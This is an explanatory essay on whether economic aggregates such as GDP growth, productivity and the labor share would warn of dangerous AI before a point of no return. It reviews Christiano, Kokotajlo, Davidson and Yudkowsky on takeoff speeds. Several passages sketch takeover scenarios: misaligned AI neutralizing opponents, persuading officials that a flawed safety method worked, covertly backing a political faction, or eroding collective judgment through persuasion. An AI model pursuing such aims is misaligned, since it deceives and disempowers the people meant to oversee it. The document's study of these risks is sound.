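# GDP growth and other economic aggregates as late warning signs of dangerous AI capability

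## What economic aggregates measure and what a warning sign must do

Economic aggregates are statistics for a whole economy, such as its total output, its output per hour of work, or the share of its income that goes to workers. Governments use them to plan budgets, and central banks use them to set interest rates. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence also use them to gauge how far AI has advanced, because they think AI powerful enough to be dangerous would first make economies grow much faster. Others think people could lose control of AI while growth still looked ordinary. In that case, the aggregates would be lagging indicators, which change after the event, but people need a leading indicator, which changes before it.

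### Output, productivity and the labor share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that one country produces in a period. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a print shop pays an AI company $40 for artwork and uses it in wedding invitations that it sells to a couple for $100, GDP rises by $100, not $140, because the price of the invitations already includes the artwork. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American figure. Its glossary entry, BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, equivalently defines GDP as the value of everything produced minus the value of what producers used up in production. So AI services that businesses buy as everyday inputs add to GDP only through what those businesses sell.

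Gross world product (GWP) is the same quantity for the whole world, so its growth rate understates a boom in one country. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 10% in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, GWP would grow by 4.75%.

Growth figures in the news are normally "real", meaning adjusted for inflation. If the money value of a country's output rises by 5% and prices rise by 2%, real growth is about 3%.

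Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all inputs, including machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* distinguishes the two using three imaginary ditch-digging firms. Alice has ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob has two people and an excavator, and they also dig a mile a day, so his labor productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have equal total inputs and equal TFP. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher, and it is hard to say why, though perhaps he schedules the work better.

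For a whole economy, TFP growth is what remains after statisticians have accounted for the growth of the inputs they can measure. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, uses a formula from the economist Robert Solow:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labor's share of income × growth of labor)

If an economy's output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital receives 40% of income and labor 60%, then TFP growth is 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8%. Labor productivity grows by about 2%, and the other 1.2 points come from workers having more equipment. A wave of data-center construction could therefore raise labor productivity with little change in TFP. For comparison, US labor productivity outside farming and government has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the BLS.

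The labor share is the fraction of income that workers receive. The BLS data series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as labor compensation in a sector divided by that sector's output in current dollars. GDN Online reported that the US share on this measure was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Other measures divide pay by the income of the entire economy and give different figures, so a labor share is hard to interpret without its definition.

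The labor share can change when output does not. A firm that produces $100 of services and pays its staff $60 has a labor share of 60%. If it replaces half the staff with software it owns and produces the same output, the share drops to 30%. But the share also falls for reasons unrelated to AI. GDN Online's report attributes decades of decline partly to weaker unions and globalization.

### Growth rates and doubling times

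People who write about AI and growth switch freely between annual rates and doubling times. If output doubles in T years at a steady annual rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives these conversions:

| Output doubles in | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 23 years | 3% |

The bottom row roughly describes the present. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. After ten years, an economy growing 3% a year is about a third larger, while one growing 30% a year is almost fourteen times as large.

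### How growth became a yardstick for AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term was not originally a claim about growth rates. A more detailed version of the definition listed several ways to qualify. AI might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might perform, at roughly human cost, the work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might themselves drive the transition, which could change who holds power in the world without adding much to output.

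Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, then put a number on the idea to forecast it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described transformative AI as software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition was attractive because it applied whether the software was one program or many, and whether or not it could feel or love. Cotra conceded that the definition was not very concrete about what the AI would do.

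A tenfold jump has some historical precedent. In the long-run estimates used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30%, and Davidson calls anything above that rate "explosive growth". He gives Cotra's own threshold as roughly 20–30%. But the older figures are far less reliable than modern ones, and the recent record is evidence against another jump, since output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for more than a century.

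Cotra's full definition of transformative AI has a condition that people often drop. As *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* quotes it, the software must cause a tenfold acceleration on the assumption that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. With that level of adoption, the world economy would more than double within four years of the software's completion. But software could meet the definition while hospitals, factories and ministries were still deciding whether to buy it, before it had any visible effect on GWP. A forecast of transformative AI in this sense is therefore a forecast about software, and the jump in GWP could come later.

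Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth to define a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from limited to overwhelming influence. In a February 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated passage by passage, he said that a slow takeoff would contain a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Growth would average about 19% a year for four years, roughly six times the present rate, before it ever reached 100%. The definition covers only the speed of growth, not who is in control. Treating the four-year doubling as an alarm therefore also assumes that AI could not take control before the doubling was well under way.

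Cotra has since proposed milestones that don't involve a growth rate. One, from a January 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Cotra's reason was that AI that killed everyone before reaching this stage would also destroy itself. A second, from another 2026 post in the newsletter, is based on how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped work. Today, every major sector would lose all of its output.

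### Takeover and the point of no return

AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A takeover happens when such AI gains control that people cannot take back. It need not involve human extinction. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might hold firm control and still depend on people for important physical work, but adds that it is confusing what should count as a takeover.

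For planning, the date to watch may be the point of no return rather than the visible takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, makes this case in the short essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, and defines the point of no return as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In one of the essay's examples, a developer has a superhuman system that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors will soon release their own versions, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. AI might need years to conquer anything, but the outcome is already fixed. In another, AI-powered persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

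In a third example, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and begun to speed it up, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Growth may well be rising before the point of no return in this case, but the profits behind the rise also prevent anyone from acting on it.

A warning has to come before the point of no return, because after it there is little left to do. If that point came in 2029 and the visible takeover in 2034, a signal in 2031 would be two years too late, even though the takeover was still three years away. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, whose effects come long after their causes, so the time to focus on is when people can still act. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that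 case, the single date stands for a period in which options close one after another, and a warning could come in time for some of them but not others.

### The timing test

Whether growth would give warning depends on several dates and delays. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, compares the AI capabilities that speed up growth with the capabilities that lead to a point of no return, and points out that each set takes some time to have its effect. A usable warning involves two further delays, because somebody has to notice the change in the statistics and then somebody has to act. An economic aggregate warns in time only if

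date of growth-producing capability + adoption lag + reporting and detection lag + time to respond

comes before

date of power-seizing capability + time from that capability to the point of no return.

The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI being used widely enough to change output. Informed guesses about its length vary widely, and even one person's estimate can span a wide range. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* considers a related gap, between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Output would presumably start to change before AI did half of those jobs, so the lag that matters for the test could be shorter.

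The reporting and detection lag includes both the publication delay (the BEA releases its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends) and the time analysts need to become confident that a change is real and that AI caused it. Faster productivity growth can also come from better-trained workers or better management. The time to respond is how long people need to act on the warning, such as by passing a law, negotiating a treaty or finishing a piece of safety research.

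Two invented cases show how much turns on the delays. Both start from the same growth-producing capability at the beginning of 2026.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-producing capability | 2026 | 2026 |
| Adoption lag | 4 years | 0.5 years |
| Reporting and detection lag | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Time to respond | 1 year | 1 year |
| Response complete | 2032 | 2028 |
| Point of no return | 2029 | 2030 |
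| Margin | 3 years too late | 2 years to spare |

If adoption is slow, output does not accelerate until 2030, a year after the point of no return, so even perfect statistics and an instant response would not help. If adoption is fast, output accelerates in mid-2026, analysts recognize the change by the start of 2027, and the response is complete two years before the point of no return.

Suppose the point of no return in the slow case comes in the middle of 2031 instead. Output then accelerates a year and a half before control is lost, and analysts see the acceleration, but the response is not complete until 2032, half a year too late. So even if growth accelerates before takeover, it can be a mistake to rely on it as the alarm.

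Three positions on the order of events disagree about different terms of this test. Christiano and others expect output to accelerate first. They think AI will be capable of producing growth well before it is capable of seizing power, because somewhat weaker AI would already be extremely useful. Their view also requires the adoption lag to be short compared with that gap. Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the 2021 debate, doubt that the growth-producing capabilities must come first. They expect adoption to be slow and the step from power-seizing capability to a point of no return to be quick. Those who think growth will stay moderate even with very capable AI dispute the first term. If they are right, AI may never produce explosive growth, and a warning sign set at that threshold would not appear even if people were losing control.

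## The case that output accelerates before AI can take over

The view that growth comes first owes most to Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the source of the four-year doubling criterion. Many people in AI safety then pictured a world that would look much like 2018 until one developer suddenly gained a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that AI would eventually become powerful enough to provide such an advantage, but he expected the years before that to be chaotic and very visibly shaped by AI.

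### The argument of *Takeoff speeds*

Christiano argues that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. He also argues that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect. If incredibly powerful AI could double world output in a year, very powerful AI might still increase it by 50%. He expected the gap between the two to last years, rather than months or decades.

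Weaker AI changes output only if people use it, and Christiano expects them to because using it is profitable. Developers will also have spent years trying to make their systems useful, so he expects the systems to become more useful fairly steadily.

In the last step of the argument, Christiano treats output growth as a sign of dangerous AI, not a cause of the danger. AI that can speed up the whole economy should bring other large changes at about the same time, including military advantages. If some AI could defeat every army, slightly weaker AI should already have transformed factories, laboratories and the armies themselves. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that had already changed drastically, and many people would already be alarmed.

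Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction releases almost no energy, and a slightly larger one can destroy a city. He thought the best argument that AI might behave similarly was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers select AI for being useful. Yudkowsky rejects both that answer and the doubling criterion.

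Christiano applied the same argument to self-improving AI, saying that AI that improves itself slowly will come before AI that improves itself quickly. This gives less reason to expect output to accelerate before AI becomes dangerous, because AI that modestly speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside a few companies and could help them build a dangerous system before their customers notice much.

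Output could also be a poor measure of AI capability if AI improves some things far more than others. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes cheaper and half on things that it doesn't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 55% of what they did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys about twice as much. The second AI is a thousand times better at cutting those costs, but measured output is only about 10% higher.

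### What happens if AI output triples every year

Even steady progress in AI might not produce a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it makes little difference to the total until shortly before it dominates.

Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is just human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If AI output is a fraction *a* of human output, total output doubles over the next year when

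(1 + 3a) / (1 + a) = 2,

which gives a = 1. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI produces exactly as much as people do. Counting back from that moment, with human output fixed at 100, gives these figures:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
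| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Over the four years to year 0, output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. But human output would normally grow too. If it grows by 3% a year, total output grows by a factor of about 2.2, so the takeoff counts as slow.

It only narrowly counts, though. If human output grows 3% a year, the first four-year doubling is complete only about two months before the one-year doubling begins, so anyone who waited for the full doubling would get almost no notice. Someone watching for 7% growth would get about two years more, although AI would be producing only a tenth as much as people when growth reached that rate.

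The result also depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples each year. If it quadruples instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces about half as much as people, and total output has grown by only two-thirds in the previous four years. The takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI improved smoothly throughout. He put the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff at roughly a tripling per year and thought AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote.

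He nevertheless expected several things to slow the takeoff, above all complementarity. Two inputs are complements, in his sense, when they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. A simple formula with this property is

output = (√human output + √AI output)²,

where each term on the right is what people or AI could produce alone. When AI alone could produce 1% of what people produce, adding it raises total output by 21%, because (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21. AI therefore has a visible effect much earlier. The next table compares the cases, with human output growing by 3% a year in each.

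| | Substitutes, AI output triples | Substitutes, AI output quadruples | Complements, AI output triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling begins | 97% | 49% | 158% |
| Growth of total output over the previous four years | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Time from the end of the first four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling | 2 months | none: no four-year doubling comes first | 2.2 years |

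The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why Christiano said even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. One source of complementarity is that AI can do short tasks before it can do long ones, so people have to break up the work and put the pieces together. He guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

One commenter on the post replied that complementarity would be low enough to ignore, because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process left at the old speed limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI instantly does half of a job and a person does the rest at the old speed, the job goes twice as fast, and if AI does nine-tenths, it goes ten times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes when the last part is automated, which is also when people stop being necessary. A severe enough bottleneck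 can hold growth down for much longer, which is part of why Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect moderate growth even from very capable AI.

Christiano listed further reasons for a slower takeoff. Computers and other equipment take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double what they discover. Investment in AI also can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But almost all AI systems might work on AI research, even though very few people do. Progress could then speed up when AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions, while it was still a small part of world output.

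Despite these considerations, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30% when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* and, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about a third around the time of his debate with Yudkowsky. In the comment with the tripling model he raised it to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He gave less than 10% to a sudden leap with little warning.

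He thought the most important unknown was how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it earned tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. There could also be too little time for a slow takeoff. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* summarizes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. For output to double over four years before AI can do every job, AI that could do fewer than a fifth of jobs would already have to be speeding up growth.

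### Usefulness, product cycles and broad automation

People who expect growth first also point out that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to seize power. Software that reads X-rays well can earn money even if it can do nothing else, while taking control of a country would require combining many skills to overcome people who resist. So AI will almost certainly learn to do something valuable before it can take over.

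But an AI with one useful skill would barely change world output. If it raised output by half in an industry that made up 2% of the world economy, the result would be a one-time rise of 1% in world output. Meeting the four-year criterion takes growth averaging 19% a year, which requires AI to be useful almost everywhere. A takeover needs only one route to succeed, and Kokotajlo thinks some routes could become possible early.

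Slow adoption would widen this gap. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano answered this worry by pointing to the short development cycles of AI products. A company can give all its customers a better model overnight, whereas a new aircraft or drug takes years to reach anyone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that firms can take on AI labor more easily than they can hire people. An employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm can copy an AI worker it has already checked. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks AI as capable as they are would quickly earn trillions. He read the AI companies' much smaller revenue as evidence that their models weren't close to that level.

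However, a short development cycle for the product doesn't shorten the customer's own processes. A hospital that gets a new model overnight may still need months to test it, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Competition could reduce these delays. If a few countries grew by 20% or 30% a year with AI, others would be under pressure to drop rules that held them back, but that pressure would start only after the first countries' output had accelerated. Revenue also reflects only the models that companies choose to sell, and a developer that expects a large advantage from automating its own research might keep its best system and most of its computers for that.

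Whether research or ordinary work matters more is therefore central to the dispute. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from research. Researchers are a small part of the workforce. If they did 2% of an economy's work and office staff did 40%, AI that made office staff 50% more productive could raise output by as much as 20%. If AI's largest effects come from ordinary work, they will come from millions of customers using it, and output will rise as AI spreads.

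This is a good argument about where AI's economic value comes from, but research that adds little to output could still produce AI that is able to seize power. The disagreement then depends on how far AI can improve through research alone. In November 2026 Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. They mainly debated a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil thought this was perhaps 10–20% likely within three years (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work was 2040, which leaves more than a decade for faster growth to appear first. But even 10–20% is a large probability for an outcome in which growth might give no warning.

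### Past doublings of world output

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, searched history for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in a period up to four times as long. If that had never happened, a fast takeoff, as the doubling criterion defines it, would be unprecedented.

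There were two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BCE but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 does not count as a third exception. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 may have been recovery.

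The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, which supports Christiano's view. Growth accelerated enormously, but slower doublings still came before faster ones. However, the earlier of the two exceptions coincides with the start of the agricultural revolution around 9000 BCE, which is the other major transition people compare to transformative AI.

The data are weak evidence either way. AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia table that relied mostly on estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong in 1998. The oldest period has so few estimates that AI Impacts had to extrapolate to rule out an earlier doubling. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would take about 45,000 years at a constant pace. The page also has a warning from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was "temporarily wrong", and the warning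 was still there after the page's last update that September. At most, the check supports the claim that smooth acceleration has been usual since about 3000 BCE. It doesn't test whether anyone could have seized power before output rose.

### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano's own forecasts have since become much more alarming. From November 9 to 11, 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with the sentence he considered most important, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He said that much of the risk lay later in the three years, but that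 there was already meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

A week later Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went as fast as they could. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

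These dates are hard to reconcile with a four-year doubling of world output before takeover. For a four-year doubling to finish by November 2029, the end of Christiano's three years, it would have had to start by November 2025. The world economy grew by about 3% in the first of those four years, so it would have to grow by about 25% a year in the next three. For the doubling to finish by November 2027, output would have to grow by about 83% in a single year. These figures imply that Christiano's 10% for the next year is almost entirely the probability of takeover before any four-year doubling, and much of his coin flip probably is too.

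Christiano's earlier reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the comment with the tripling model, he wrote that a slow takeoff was easy to imagine if transformative AI came in the 2030s, which he then thought most likely, and harder to imagine if it came in the 2020s. The mechanism he describes has also changed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of labor in AI research. He also explained to Patel how a system trained entirely inside a data center could still be beyond human control. That path skips the step in *Takeoff speeds* where people use weaker AI across the economy.

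The 2018 argument could still be right about a slower path. Its first step may well have held, since AI companies released a long series of steadily better systems before November 2026. But on the new dates, growth would not have time to respond. If developers or governments slowed AI research while letting businesses keep adopting existing systems, there would be more time, and output could still accelerate before AI could take over.

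## The case that control is lost before output accelerates

In 2020, when Kokotajlo wrote his essay against GDP as a metric, many AI forecasters defined what they were forecasting by its effect on growth. Kokotajlo thought nothing except AI was likely to speed up the world economy within twenty years, since space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all seemed unlikely to do it that soon. Some AI capability would therefore come before any acceleration in output, and also before any point of no return brought about by AI. Growth and loss of control are both effects of AI progress, and neither causes the other. Kokotajlo compared forecasting AI from growth trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

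### The burden of proof

Growth and loss of control depend on different AI skills, each with its own delay. Kokotajlo concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time, because they would have to show that the skills are closely related and the delays about equally long.

In an invented example, a forecaster expects growth to accelerate two years before the point of no return, with a standard deviation of three years for each date. If the errors in the two dates are unrelated, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 years, and there is a 32% chance that people lose control before growth accelerates (assuming normal distributions). If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 1.9 years and the chance falls to 15%. Some correlation is likely, because faster AI progress would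 probably bring both dates forward.

Uncertainty alone therefore gives a substantial chance of no warning, but it doesn't make that outcome more likely than not. Kokotajlo accepted in the essay that the point of no return could also come years after growth had noticeably accelerated (to something like 9% a year). He later went further, saying that most of the risk from AI came from cases in which control is lost first.

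He also offers a shorter argument. If the important AI skills arrive together, AI goes quickly from nearly useless to good at everything, and growth responds too late to matter. If they arrive separately, the skills for growth and the skills for taking power could come in either order. But this leaves out the case Christiano has in mind, in which the skills arrive together but slowly, and AI becomes a little more useful and a little more dangerous each year. Growth could then give years of notice, so the argument depends on whether there are plausible ways to lose control that don't involve growth.

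### Ways to lose control without faster growth

Kokotajlo's essay lists eight such scenarios and allows for others nobody has thought of. In one, AI improves itself so fast that it goes from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply in almost no time. In a milder version, a new research tool could raise growth to 10% a year but takes three years to spread. If tools keep improving in the meantime, researchers may have built several better generations before the first one noticeably raises output, and one of those may be able to end human control within months.

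AI could also gain political or military power with skills that may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. Faster growth requires people or machines to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, although Kokotajlo concedes that many wars last longer.

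At first, an AI might only need to neutralize the people who could stop it, after which delay would favor the AI. If it is misaligned because its developers used a flawed safety method, it only has to persuade officials that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, which many respected people will already be saying. Several competing misaligned AIs could still share an interest in winning that argument, much as European empires fought each other while conquering other peoples. The leaders of a company or government project who dismissed the risk could also use obedient AI to win it.

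This probably looked easier in 2020 than it does now. Kokotajlo described the opposition then as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. By November 2026 it included Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

Growth can also stay low because the owners of the best AI keep it to themselves. In a cold war between great powers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. AI-powered persuasion could damage collective judgment (Kokotajlo's example is tribal politics) long before AI could do most jobs. A catastrophe may also be easier to cause than faster growth. Kokotajlo notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. But such a catastrophe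 might leave nobody in control, so it isn't necessarily a takeover.

Kokotajlo also answered the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power. He replied that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks people do, perhaps 30%, to accelerate growth. It didn't seem crazy to him that those tasks would already include everything needed for at least one of the scenarios, but he gave no calculation for this. However, Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, thought AI would be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity.

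But AI that can do a task may not be used for it. Davidson put world output at about $100 trillion a year, with about half going to workers, so doing 60% of the work would be worth about $30 trillion. He still saw roughly a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year before it could disempower humanity. An extra $3 trillion would be a one-time 3% rise in output. Spread over three years, it would add about one percentage point to annual growth, far too little to meet Christiano's four-year criterion. So on Davidson's numbers, the chance that AI could disempower humanity before growth met the criterion was at least 15% and probably much higher.

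### An AI that costs $1 million a day

AI could also gain power before it accelerates growth because it may at first be too expensive for widespread use. Developers tend to reach a new capability with a very expensive system and then make it cheaper. AI has to cost less than workers before firms will use it to automate ordinary jobs, but Kokotajlo suggests that a single very smart AI could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day to run.

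That comes to $365 million a year, which a large company or a government could afford. Ten million copies, a number equal to well under 1% of the world's workforce, would cost $3.65 quadrillion a year, about thirty times world output. The AI's price would have to fall by a factor of 3,650, or almost twelve halvings, to reach the $100,000 a year that a firm might pay a skilled employee.

How long this takes depends on how fast AI gets cheaper to run. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every six months. At that rate, an AI could be affordable to one powerful group for six years before it was worth using in ordinary jobs. Forethought also cites an informal estimate that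 the total cost of running language models has been halving every 3.6 months, which would shorten the gap to three and a half years.

However, recent AI doesn't have this cost structure. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that, by Forethought's estimate, the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. A developer that trained a dangerous model would immediately have a large workforce whose labor it could sell. Kokotajlo's example fits better if AI first matches experts by thinking for a very long time. Forethought considers systems that need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. A few thousand experts wouldn't visibly change world output, but they could advise a government or run a research laboratory.

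An expensive AI could even make growth look reassuring. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, and the point of no return passes. But because the AI is so expensive and heavily restricted, the economy changes slowly, and world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By Christiano's criterion this is a slow takeoff, even though control was lost near the beginning.

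Kokotajlo also describes the opposite case, in which firms take years to adopt AI, so people lose control while growth is still normal. By then they have had plenty of other warnings, including smaller failures, very profitable products and obvious progress in research. He would therefore judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether failures have happened that people could learn from, how many people are worried, and whether several projects are close to the lead. These are all harder to measure than output, but Kokotajlo replied that a vague definition of the right thing was better than a precise definition of something else. He thought the market value of AI companies would be a better proxy than growth.

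### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo uses colonial conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and in the estimates Kokotajlo used, world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching world output would have seen the change about 150 years after much of the world had lost its chance to prevent European domination. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150-year lag would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

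The data behind this are thin, because nobody measured world output at the time and errors in the reconstructions could be as large as the changes that matter here. In one series that Kokotajlo consulted, world output grew by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700, up from 0.12% in the previous half-century, but it also grew by 0.47% a year between 1300 and 1350, a period that ended with the Black Death.

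Christiano objected that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast by 1700. He relied on population estimates, which he considered more robust for single countries than for the world:

| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

British growth nearly tripled after 1500, so someone tracking British growth would have noticed a change much earlier than someone tracking world growth. Spain supports Kokotajlo's argument better, because it conquered far more of the Americas than Britain did before 1700, yet its population growth hardly changed.

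Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country is a better guide than the world. But he thought an observer would first have recognized a new era around 1700, when the point of no return had already passed. Christiano compared this to US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven, with observers becoming sure only at the end. Growth would average about 5% a year during the first doubling and 10% during the second. Kokotajlo thought respectable economists could still attribute this growth to recovery and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling.

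By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo said that the colonial precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return. He had already warned against relying heavily on it, because it isn't clear what in colonial history corresponds to a failure of AI alignment. Still, it shows that one group can gain lasting control over others while growth is modest enough for contemporaries to explain it away.

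### Yudkowsky's view that growth stays ordinary until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further than Kokotajlo. In the 2021 debate, he told Christiano that he mainly expected a world in which "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". AI might then transform the solar system within days, but no four-year doubling of economic output would come first.

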